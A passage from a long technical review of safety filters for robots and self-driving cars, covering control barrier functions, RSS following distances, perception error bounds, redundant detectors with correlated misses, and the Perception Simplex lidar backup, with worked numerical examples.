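Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter chooses the one closest to what the planner wanted:

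minimise (u − u_plan)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

where u is the command that the filter sends. For many machines dh/dt is a linear function of u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Suppose that a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. The robot moves towards the person at speed v while the person walks towards the robot at speed w, so the distance shrinks at v + w. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

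v ≤ (d − 0.5) − w

If the planner requests 1.5 m/s and the person is standing still, the filter doesn't change the command until the distance falls to 2 m. At 1 m it cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the limit is 0.5 m/s at 2 m. At 1.5 m the robot must stand still, and at any shorter distance it has to back away. If the perception software misclassifies the walking person as a fixed object, it sets w to zero, and at 2 m the filter lets the robot continue at three times the correct speed.

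This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A more realistic h also subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

where a is the strongest braking available. The command u is now an acceleration. For a person who is standing still, dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

For a robot with v = 1.5 m/s and a = 1.5 m/s², h is 1.5 m at a distance of 2.75 m, and the robot may hold its speed. At 2 m, h is 0.75 m and the robot must brake at 0.75 m/s². If it is still moving at 1.5 m/s at 1.25 m, h is zero and the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s², the most the robot can deliver. A control barrier function is valid only if, everywhere in the safe region, at least one command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. Hsu and colleagues note that finding such a function for a complex robot is difficult and that existing methods work only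 for restricted types of systems.

### A barrier function on a real robot arm

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a robot arm that works near a person. A stereo camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor checks the person's position. Here h is the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm made an emergency stop now, minus a margin of 0.25 m.

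Their settings allow a reaction time of 0.15 s and braking at 2.5 m/s². An arm moving at 1 m/s then travels 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 m before it stops, which takes 0.55 s. A person approaching at a steady 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m in that time, so

h = d − 0.35 − 0.88 − 0.25 = d − 1.48 m

If the tracking software reports that the same person is standing still, h doesn't reach zero until the distance is 0.60 m.

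In 15,000 seconds of simulation, an arm with the new filter completed 789 laps of its task and reached 93% of its programmed points. An arm with a conventional speed limit completed only 41 laps, because the limit assumed a constant walking speed for the worker and the arm kept stopping. A variant that could stray freely from its path completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of the points and swung into the worker's space.

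On the real robot, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved quickly and the arm could not reverse at once. In 0.0004% of control cycles, the solver also found no solution in time, so the arm repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles per second, this happened about once every eight minutes. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee depends on the person's acceleration staying constant while the arm brakes and on the 0.25 m margin absorbing any deviation. Their recordings show the margin being used up even without a misclassification. They suggest enlarging it, which would slow the arm again.

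### Computing the worst case

Reachability analysis computes the safe region, so an engineer doesn't have to find a suitable h. Its most general form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, models safety as a game between the robot, which tries to avoid a collision, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses the worst possible disturbances. A computer works backwards from the collision states and assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that would ever occur if both sides played perfectly. Wherever V(x) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe against any disturbance in the model. These states form the largest possible safe region, so a filter built on V interferes as little as it safely can.

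This method requires a lot of computation. With 100 grid values for each variable, a problem with six variables has 100⁶, or a trillion, grid points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A single pedestrian on a flat street requires four, two for position and two for velocity.

A form that needs less computation works forwards in time. It computes every place that each road user could reach in the next few seconds and keeps the car out of those places. Some versions use traffic rules to shrink the regions for other vehicles, since otherwise the car could hardly move. The regions then depend on how the software classifies each road user. If it mislabels a pedestrian as a car, the region may leave out a sudden step sideways into the lane.

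### The RSS formula for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with proofs developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

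For a car that follows another, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the object in front.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a_acc is the strongest acceleration that the rear car might apply during the response time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve.
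- b_f is the hardest braking that the rear car expects of the object in front.

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it was speeding up when the danger arose. The last term subtracts the distance the front object would travel while braking. When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must start braking within time ρ and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof shows that a car that always responds this way never hits the object in front, provided that the object doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f.

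Consider a car moving at 12 m/s (43 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s². A person is standing in the lane, so v_f = 0:

d_min = 12 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + (12 + 0.5 × 2)²/(2 × 5) = 6 + 0.25 + 16.9 = 23.15 m

Now suppose that the software labels the person a vehicle and credits it with a forward speed of 12 m/s and braking of 8 m/s². The formula subtracts the distance that this imaginary vehicle would need to stop:

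d_min = 23.15 − 12²/(2 × 8) = 23.15 − 9 = 14.15 m

The filter therefore allows the car to come 9 m closer than is safe. If the filter begins to respond when the person is 14.15 m away, and the car holds its speed during the response time, the car hits the person at 7.9 m/s (28 km/h). If the car accelerates during that time, as the formula permits, it hits them at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

Software can assume an object's speed from its label, as Uber's 2018 software did when it assigned goals to objects based on their labels. If the software assumes the wrong speed for a stationary person, a tracker that measures the distance to that person should soon correct it, because a car travelling at 12 m/s closes the distance by 12 m every second. But the car gets 6 m closer for each half-second that the correction is delayed.

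If the detector misses the person altogether, the filter has nothing to put into the formula and passes the planner's command to the car unchanged.

None of this contradicts the proof, which applies only if the inputs are right. Hsu and colleagues argue that critics are wrong to read such guarantees as promises of absolute safety. A guarantee lists the conditions under which a particular kind of accident can't happen, and engineers have to establish separately that those conditions hold. For a filter that protects pedestrians, one condition is that the system detects each pedestrian and estimates their motion correctly, or nearly so.

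Setting b_f to infinity removes the last term of the formula, so the car keeps enough distance to stop for a stationary object, whatever the label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this setting because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. At 12 m/s, the gap of 23.15 m is 1.9 seconds of travel, which many drivers leave anyway. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap behind a vehicle of the same speed would grow from 55 m to 111 m. Ignoring the label would therefore be more practical for a low-speed vehicle than for a car on a motorway. This setting does not help when the car fails to detect a person. For that case, the researchers rely on at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object.

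### Allowing for a bounded error

The filter can also be designed to account for measurement error. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) add a safety buffer to the condition on dh/dt. If the estimated state is never further than ε from the true one, a large enough buffer restores the guarantee. The necessary buffer is proportional to ε and can also grow with the size of the command. They tested the method on a simulated Segway.

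For the robot that must stay 0.5 m from a stationary person, the new condition is simple:

v ≤ d_est − 0.5 − ε

where d_est is the estimated distance. With an error bound of 0.3 m and an estimated distance of 2 m, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s. In effect, the robot treats the person as 0.3 m closer than they appear.

This works well when the detector finds the person but slightly misjudges the distance. But if the detector misses a person 2 m away, and the nearest object it reports is a wall at 10 m, the error is 8 m. With an error bound of 0.3 m, the filter would still permit full speed. An engineer could set ε to 8 m, but then the robot would stand still whenever the nearest detected object was within 8.5 m, which rules out most indoor work.

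*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the buffer less restrictive by bounding only overestimates of the safety margin. Overestimates can cause a collision, whereas underestimates only make the machine cautious. The paper derives this bound from a limit on the initial estimation error and a model of how the error changes over time. Failing to detect a person also leads to an overestimate, but this error doesn't follow such a model. It can jump from centimetres to metres between two camera frames when someone walks into shadow.

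### Wider margins for unfamiliar scenes

Engineers usually measure ε on test data that resemble the training data. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, point out that the true error can far exceed this figure when a network meets something unlike its training data. Their filter therefore adjusts its margin from moment to moment:

margin = largest error ratio in calibration × current uncertainty

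The error ratio is the network's actual error divided by its uncertainty score, measured on familiar data after removing outliers. Two ways of scoring uncertainty were tried. One trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ. The other, SCOD, compares a single network's response to a new input with its responses to the training data.

The filter was tested in simulation on a small car with a lidar. The network had learned to locate round obstacles up to 0.5 m in radius. The trials with unfamiliar obstacles used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m.

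| Obstacles | Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No error margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar | No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar | Adaptive, several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

A second simulation used a four-legged robot with a camera and a controller designed to steer it at the obstacle. The filter without a margin allowed collisions in 2% of trials in familiar scenes and in 97% when the obstacle was a cube in washed-out light that imitated fog. With either adaptive margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 trials. However, the robot had no goal to reach, so standing still would also have avoided every collision.

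These results are useful, particularly the 97%, which shows how completely a barrier filter can fail when its estimates are wrong. They don't prove that the adaptive version is safe, and Yun and Azizan claim only "empirical safety assurances". In the car test with SCOD, the computed error range contained the true distance just 21% of the time, yet the car avoided every obstacle, so something other than the theorem must explain part of the success. One reason may be that the filter treats a circle around the whole obstacle as unsafe, which leaves spare room beside a star or triangle. The comparison also lacks a filter with a fixed margin, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting the margin.

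Both tests used a single stationary obstacle that was always present and whose size the filter knew. The network only had to estimate the obstacle's location, not detect or classify it. Around people, the method would depend on the uncertainty score rising when the network makes a mistake. If the network confidently mistook a pedestrian for a car, the score would be low and the filter would keep only a narrow safety margin.

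### GUARDIAN

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built a filter for cameras that an attacker may be manipulating. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, start from the fact that tiny changes to an image can push a neural network's output a long way. Their filter works in four steps:

1. It takes the camera image and a limit on how much an attacker could have changed each pixel.
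2. A verification program computes the full range of estimates that the network could have produced from any image within that limit.
3. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure beforehand. The true state must then lie somewhere in the resulting set.
4. The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to check whether the planned command is safe for every state in the set. If it isn't, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst-case outcome.

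In a simulated test, an aircraft steered by camera as it taxied along a runway at 5 m/s. An attack on the images drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on the runway with the filter. All 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the camera data also stayed on the runway.

The proof holds only if the limit on the attacker's changes and the bound on the network's ordinary error are both correct, and the set of possible states is small enough that, near the edge of the safe region, one command is safe for all of them. The filter must check the last condition while the machine is running.

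GUARDIAN adapts better than a fixed margin. In a small test problem, the team compared it with three filters based on control barrier functions. When they doubled the measurement error, the filter similar to Dean and colleagues' could no longer find a permissible command, but GUARDIAN kept the system safe. The main obstacle is scaling to larger problems. The runway images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the reachability computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

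A gross misclassification can violate both error bounds. An image of a pedestrian carrying a large box differs too much from the training images for the limit on pixel changes to apply. The bound on ordinary error has to cover the network's worst mistake, which may be about a metre for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on an empty runway. No useful bound exists for a detector like the one in Fraunhofer's tests, which missed a quarter of the people in difficult images. The verification step could still help when a small change to the image would turn "car" into "pedestrian", because a filter could then plan for both. It wouldn't help when the label is wrong and small changes don't alter it.

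An earlier method has the same gap. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) computed how far small image changes could shift the output of a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Their method explicitly assumes that the network is exactly right on undisturbed images, so it excludes ordinary misclassification. They say that the method extends to networks whose error on undisturbed images is bounded, but that deriving such a bound is "in general very challenging".

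### Envelopes based on risk

A filter can also work with probabilities instead of a strict bound. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS in this way. The designer chooses a risk threshold, and the filter keeps enough distance that the probability of needing more stays below the threshold. In a simulated motorway merge, changing the threshold traded safety against performance.

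The RSS example above shows how this might work for labels. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 97% to a vehicle moving at 12 m/s and 3% to a stationary person. The car needs a distance of 14.15 m in the first case and 23.15 m in the second. With a risk threshold of 5%, the shorter distance is acceptable, because the chance of needing more is 3%. With a threshold of 1%, the car must keep 23.15 m.

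This handles doubt about a label more sensibly than accepting the most likely one. It needs probabilities that match how often the classifier is wrong, instead of a maximum error. If the classifier gives the stationary person a probability of 0.1% when the true frequency of such mistakes is 3%, the filter accepts the shorter distance even with the 1% threshold. The system assigns no probability to a missed person unless it also models what it might have failed to detect. Hsu and colleagues also warn that probabilistic guarantees can fail to cover rare but extreme events, even though handling those events may be crucial.

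### Proving that space is free

One filter in the review by Hsu and colleagues does not use object labels. Its perception software identifies free space and treats everything else as a possible obstacle. The filter rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the known free space. The safety proof assumes that the robot knows its exact position, that its surroundings don't move, and that the software never marks occupied space as free.

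This means that a person whom the software fails to recognise still blocks the way, unless the software marks the spot where they stand as free. The robot or car must move more slowly wherever its sensors can't see far. For example, a car with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s² may drive at most 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) if it can confirm only 10 m of free road, even if the road beyond is empty.

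The requirement that nothing moves is unrealistic on a street, where a person can step into space that was free a moment ago. The review also describes a filter that assumes a moving person or vehicle may be in any area hidden from the sensors, and checks that the robot would detect them before a collision became unavoidable. On a street lined with parked vans, such a filter would have to slow the car near each van, because someone might step out from behind it.

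## How much protection several layers add

A safety filter can't protect a person the detector misses, so engineers often add a second detector, and sometimes a third. How much this helps depends largely on how often the detectors miss the same people.

### Misses with a shared cause

Suppose that two detectors each miss one person in a thousand, and that the car brakes if either of them detects someone. If the misses are independent, a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely. The chance that both miss is then

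0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one person in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as darkness. These shared misses affect 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 people in a million. The remaining misses are still independent and add 0.00095², or about one in a million. The total is 51 in a million, roughly fifty times what the independent calculation predicts.

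A third detector with the same weakness would hardly change this total, because the 50 shared misses would remain. It would eliminate almost all the independent misses, but there are already few of those. Halving the shared part from 5% to 2.5% would prevent 25 misses in a million. A third detector unaffected by the shared cause would do far better, because it would find all but one in a thousand of the people the other two miss.

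Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the formula also gives 51 in a million.

Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. By the same calculation as for the factory detector, showing that a pair of detectors misses fewer than one person in a million takes about three million encounters without a joint miss. If the detectors are independent, showing that each misses fewer than one in a thousand is enough, which takes about 3,700 encounters per detector. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between the detectors' misses is low enough takes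 about as much data as testing the pair directly.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly reports a hazard once in 100,000 checks, it causes 0.36 needless stops an hour, or about one every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day would make 3,600 needless stops a day. To limit each car to one needless stop in 1,000 hours, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 36 million checks.

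Research monitors have much higher error rates. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects camera images in which a detector has probably missed someone. At a setting that wrongly rejects 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. At ten images a second, however, a 5% error rate means a false alarm every two seconds. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, report a rate of at most 2% for their lidar monitor. If that rate applied to each check, 2% would mean a false alarm every five seconds at ten checks a second.

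False alarms also come in bursts. A phantom object that persists for 19 seconds, like the one in Kaul and colleagues' data, can cause one long stop instead of 190 separate ones. But persistence also makes it harder to filter out false alarms by waiting for a second check to confirm the first.

### When two layers disagree

A designer who adds a layer has to decide whether the car should brake when only one layer raises an alarm. The table is for hypothetical layers that each miss one person in a thousand and raise a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, at ten checks a second. In the columns marked "5% shared", 5% of each layer's misses and false alarms have a cause that affects all the layers at once.

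| The car brakes if | Misses per million people, independent | Misses per million people, 5% shared | Hours between needless stops, independent | Hours between needless stops, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only layer reports a hazard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Either of two does | 1 | 51 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both of two do | 1,999 | 1,949 | 278,000 | 56 |
| Any of three does | 0.001 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
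| At least two of three do | 3 | 53 | 93,000 | 56 |

Compared with a single layer, braking when either of two layers reports a hazard prevents most misses but doubles needless stops. Braking only when both report one makes needless stops rare, but the car fails to brake for almost twice as many people. If a third layer is practical, braking when any two of the three report a hazard is a good compromise. Another option is to slow gently when one of two layers reports a hazard and brake hard only when both do.

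*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested three voting rules for combining the outputs of several networks on images from a driving simulator. The results were scored by mean average precision, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A single network scored 0.522. Four networks scored 0.609 when at least two had to agree, and 0.493 when all four had to. Adding a fifth network, the least accurate of the set, lowered the score under every rule, so an extra layer can make a system worse.

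The same choice arises inside a single program that combines many checks. In Fränzle and Hein's example of a car swerving into the oncoming lane, the software treats the lane as clear only if none of 635 checks on the surrounding grid finds a pedestrian, car or motorcycle. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the software would treat an empty lane as blocked 47% of the time.

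### Do different networks make the same errors?

Nagao and Machida also counted the errors that every detector in a group made, combining misses and false alarms. In one experiment they gave the same images to up to five different networks. In another they used one network with up to five cameras, mounted side by side 30 cm apart.

| Number of networks or cameras | Errors common to all, different networks | Errors common to all, different cameras |
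|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding one different network helped about as much as adding four cameras, but the benefit shrank quickly. If five networks each erred independently 19.4% of the time, all five would be wrong together only 0.03% of the time. The actual rate was 4.4%.

Combining similar networks helped least. Two versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, had 14.5% of errors in common, and adding a third version only reduced this to 13.1%. Three networks of different designs had about 5% of errors in common. These results come from one simulated town, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

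Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Giving one network an extra layer barely changed the correlation. Training the two on separate data lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. The small effect of the extra layer is consistent with Nagao and Machida's finding that design matters, because using a different type of detector is a much larger change.

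If a correlation of 0.57 held for two pedestrian detectors that each miss one person in a thousand, both would miss the same 571 people in a million. The second detector would find only 43% of the people the first missed. This estimate is rough at best, because the networks in the experiment had error rates of about 9% to 34% on much simpler tasks.

The errors overlapped most when the networks were confident. Among the eighth of the images that the two networks classified most confidently, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, so comparing their outputs would reveal few of their confident mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different errors, but when the training pushed strongly for this, the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

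### Camera, lidar and radar

Different kinds of sensors should fail together less often, because they measure different things. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on this in their safety argument for RSS. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while a camera can fail in bad weather but isn't misled by such objects. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the errors to differ, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report one that isn't there.

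In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested how far camera and lidar complement each other by running a separate detector for each on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They checked which of 187,544 annotated objects each detector found. Both detectors found 28.4% of the pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the lidar detector found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. In total, the camera detector missed 57.9% and the lidar detector 50.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 29.4% of the pedestrians (0.579 × 0.508). The actual figure of 37.1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 between the two detectors' misses.

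The detectors' misses overlapped less at close range. Among objects of all types within 10 m, the camera detector missed 18.7%, the lidar detector missed 15.6%, and both missed the same 5.2%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 2.9%. The correlation between them was 0.16. The lidar still found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera missed, so it was a useful backup.

The miss rates themselves would be misleading as estimates of danger. The recordings include distant and partly hidden objects, and Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detector's box overlapped too little with the annotated one. A position error of 0.4 m is enough to count a person in a box 0.7 m square as missed, although a car could still brake in response to the detection. The study doesn't separate results by weather or lighting, so it can't test the argument about fog. It also didn't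 include radar.

### People whom several detectors miss

Misses also overlap because some people are harder to detect than others. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled pedestrians by age, sex and skin tone in 8,311 street images and tested eight camera-based detectors. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night the figures rose to 63.2% and 37.7%. The sample had only 591 children, very few of them at night, but all eight detectors missed children more often than adults.

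*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the 24 best methods at the time all missed children more often than adults. Children appear smaller in images, are rarer in training data, and move in more varied ways.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, using a dataset with about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned training examples. Li and colleagues first reported that the miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. Their revised analysis found no significant difference on average (miss rates were 29.7% for dark skin and 30.2% for light skin). It found that the miss rate at night was 3.4 points higher for women than for men, with almost no difference by day.

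A pedestrian's posture also affects how reliably detectors find them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The average miss rate was 22.5% at a low confidence threshold. It was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together, who are often standing still, than for people in a walking posture. Detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people facing the car (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3 points), which is worrying because people crossing the road appear side-on. Hiding a lower-body joint, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average. These differences persisted among people who appeared large in the image.

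Such differences create shared misses even between detectors that are otherwise independent. Suppose that two detectors each miss 5.2% of adults and 26% of children, close to the rates of the two best detectors in Li and colleagues' study, and that 3% of pedestrians are children. Each detector misses 5.8% of all pedestrians, so a simple multiplication predicts that both miss 0.34%. Calculating the two groups separately gives

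0.97 × 0.052² + 0.03 × 0.26² = 0.0047

or 0.47%. Children make up 13% of the people whom one detector misses, but 44% of those whom both miss. The second detector helps everyone, but it helps children least, and an average miss rate conceals this.

Adding lidar may do less to protect a motionless person at the kerb than its overall detection rate suggests. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that lidar detectors detected more pedestrians overall than camera detectors but did worse on people who were standing, sitting or lying than on people who were moving.

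### Making layers fail differently

The measurements support adding a second sensor that relies on a different physical principle, with software that uses a different method, such as label-free detection. If both layers use learned detectors, training them on separate data can help, especially if the second set contains more of the people the first detector misses. If both sets contain too few children, the detectors would still miss many of the same people.

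The layers also have to stay separate after the sensors collect their data. Many cars combine camera, lidar and radar data into a single picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that the sensors then no longer provide independent protection, and proposes two channels that can each operate the car alone. If mud covers the camera used by one channel, the other can continue driving.

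This kind of diversity doesn't protect against some faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that delays data or keeps supplying an old frame, and calibration errors that shift the apparent position of objects while every sensor seems to work normally. Giving more weight to the better sensor doesn't correct a calibration error, so the car needs a separate check of its sensors' alignment.

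Shared electronics can also undo the benefit of different sensors. If both detectors run on one computer that freezes for 4.3 seconds in every 24 hours of driving, both are unavailable for 50 millionths of the time. These freezes alone could add as many joint misses as the 5% shared cause in the first example. Separate computers and power supplies remove this weakness, but both detectors still depend on the same brakes.

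## Experiments with backup detectors and monitors

Researchers have built several backup detectors that find obstacles from the geometry of lidar points, and monitors that detect errors in other ways. Most of the evidence about them comes from recorded data and simulation.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backup that extends the Simplex architecture to obstacle detection. The backup targets missed detections because, in four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, the car had failed to detect what was ahead or had ignored it.

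### Why collision avoidance can do without labels

The design depends on an argument that the same team also sets out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). Suppose that a car has to reach a destination and that M obstacles occupy the areas O₁ to O_M. The trip succeeds if the car's position x stays outside O₁, outside O₂ and so on until it arrives. This is the same as requiring

x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

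where the right-hand side is all the occupied ground taken together. The condition contains no labels, and it doesn't even require the program to tell one object from the next.

Other details are unnecessary too. An obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath. If the program detects a wall, it does not need to detect the vehicles hidden behind it. It is also allowed to place an obstacle closer than it really is, but never much farther away.

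The argument is complete for objects that stand still but weaker for moving ones, since labels help to predict how the occupied areas will move, as Bansal and colleagues accept. Without labels, a program has to assume the widest range of movement that any road user is capable of, so it brakes needlessly more often.

### From lidar points to the brakes

A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, so at each angle it records a column of points. The team's chosen algorithm, Depth Clustering, works up each column from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road. It computes the slope between each point and the next, which is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90° on the back of a van. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

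Perception Simplex then works as follows:

1. The main driving software lists the objects that its neural networks have detected. In the experiments this was Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu.
2. The lidar algorithm makes its own list of obstacles.
3. For each obstacle on the second list, a checking program looks for an object in the same place on the first. The object must cover enough of the obstacle's width and must not be much further away.
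4. If there is no such object, the program computes everywhere the obstacle could get to while the car brakes to a halt. If that area overlaps the car's planned path, the program applies the brakes.
5. The program repeats the check whenever either list changes, and it releases the brakes once the main software has detected the obstacle.

The third step limits what the design can do about wrong labels. If the neural network detects a person but labels them a car, both lists contain an object in the right place and the program does nothing. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road. The override ends once the main software detects the deer, even if the car then hits it, because the checking program can't determine whether avoiding the deer would cause a worse crash.

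Perception Simplex is therefore a safeguard against missed detections. It helps with a misclassification only if the wrong label makes the main software drop the object from its list. It might not have stopped the Uber car in Tempe, whose software had detected the pedestrian but kept changing the label.

### A speed limit with a proof

Emergency braking works only if the lidar algorithm detects the obstacle far enough ahead. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the main software misses, provided that it drives no faster than

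v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the longest computing delay, and D is the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. The formula is the usual stopping distance, D = vL + v²/(2a), solved for v. In their simulation a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 s and D was about 21.1 m, so

v_max = √(0.075² + 2 × 7.5 × 21.09) − 0.075 = 17.71 m/s

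or 64 km/h. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, which would allow 38.6 m/s by the same formula. The guarantee covers only 21 m because the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, for which the team assumed a height of 0.75 m, and the lidar's beams spread out with distance. It had 32 beams covering 41.4° from top to bottom. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 0.5 m apart at a distance of 21 m and 2.3 m apart at 100 m. A low obstacle at 100 m can fit between two beams. Even when one beam hits it, a single point low on the obstacle can look like gently rising road, and the algorithm then needs a second point higher up to be sure.

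A better lidar raises the limit considerably. The lidar on Waymo's cars has 64 beams within 20°, and the team calculates that the algorithm would detect anything 0.5 m high throughout its 75 m range. With the same braking and margin, a car could travel at about 33 m/s (120 km/h). However, a person lying in the road may be lower than 0.5 m.

The proof also requires an obstacle at 21 m to be at least 0.37 m wide, because the simulated lidar took a reading every 1° as it turned. A person standing side-on could be narrower than that.

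The delay of 0.01 s is optimistic. In the team's measurements, the lidar algorithm and the checking program together took 8 ms on average, but their worst times add up to 48 ms. These times exclude the wait for the next lidar scan, and the formula omits the brakes' response time. With a total delay of 0.3 s, the limit would be 15.7 m/s (56 km/h), which is still fast enough for most city streets.

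Fog is a bigger problem. Using typical values for how air absorbs laser light, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would have a range of 10 m, and the speed limit would be 12.1 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 m, but its lowest beam doesn't reach the road until 3.9 m ahead, so the guarantee would not apply at any speed. The car would also need a reliable way to measure how thick the fog is, a problem the team leaves to other work.

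The theorem covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away. If a person steps off the kerb 10 m in front of a car travelling at 17.71 m/s, the car hits them at about 12.9 m/s (46 km/h), even with almost instant braking.

### Results on recorded and simulated roads

Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 98,224 annotated obstacles, including pedestrians and cyclists, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The team inspected the other 163 (2.2%) by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to faulty annotations, in which the box was larger than the object or off to one side. In the other 10, the algorithm had split a single vehicle into two boxes.

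This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. The people who reclassified the 163 cases were testing their own system and knew what each case was. Even if the 7,565 obstacles were independent, finding no misses would only rule out a rate above about one in 2,500, and they weren't independent because the same objects recur from frame to frame. The team had also excluded 5,194 obstacles that were too close for the main roof lidar, whose lowest beam meets the road 6.7 m from the sensor. Extra lidars lower on the car could cover this area, but the test did not include them. The test also did not measure how often the algorithm reported obstacles that weren't there.

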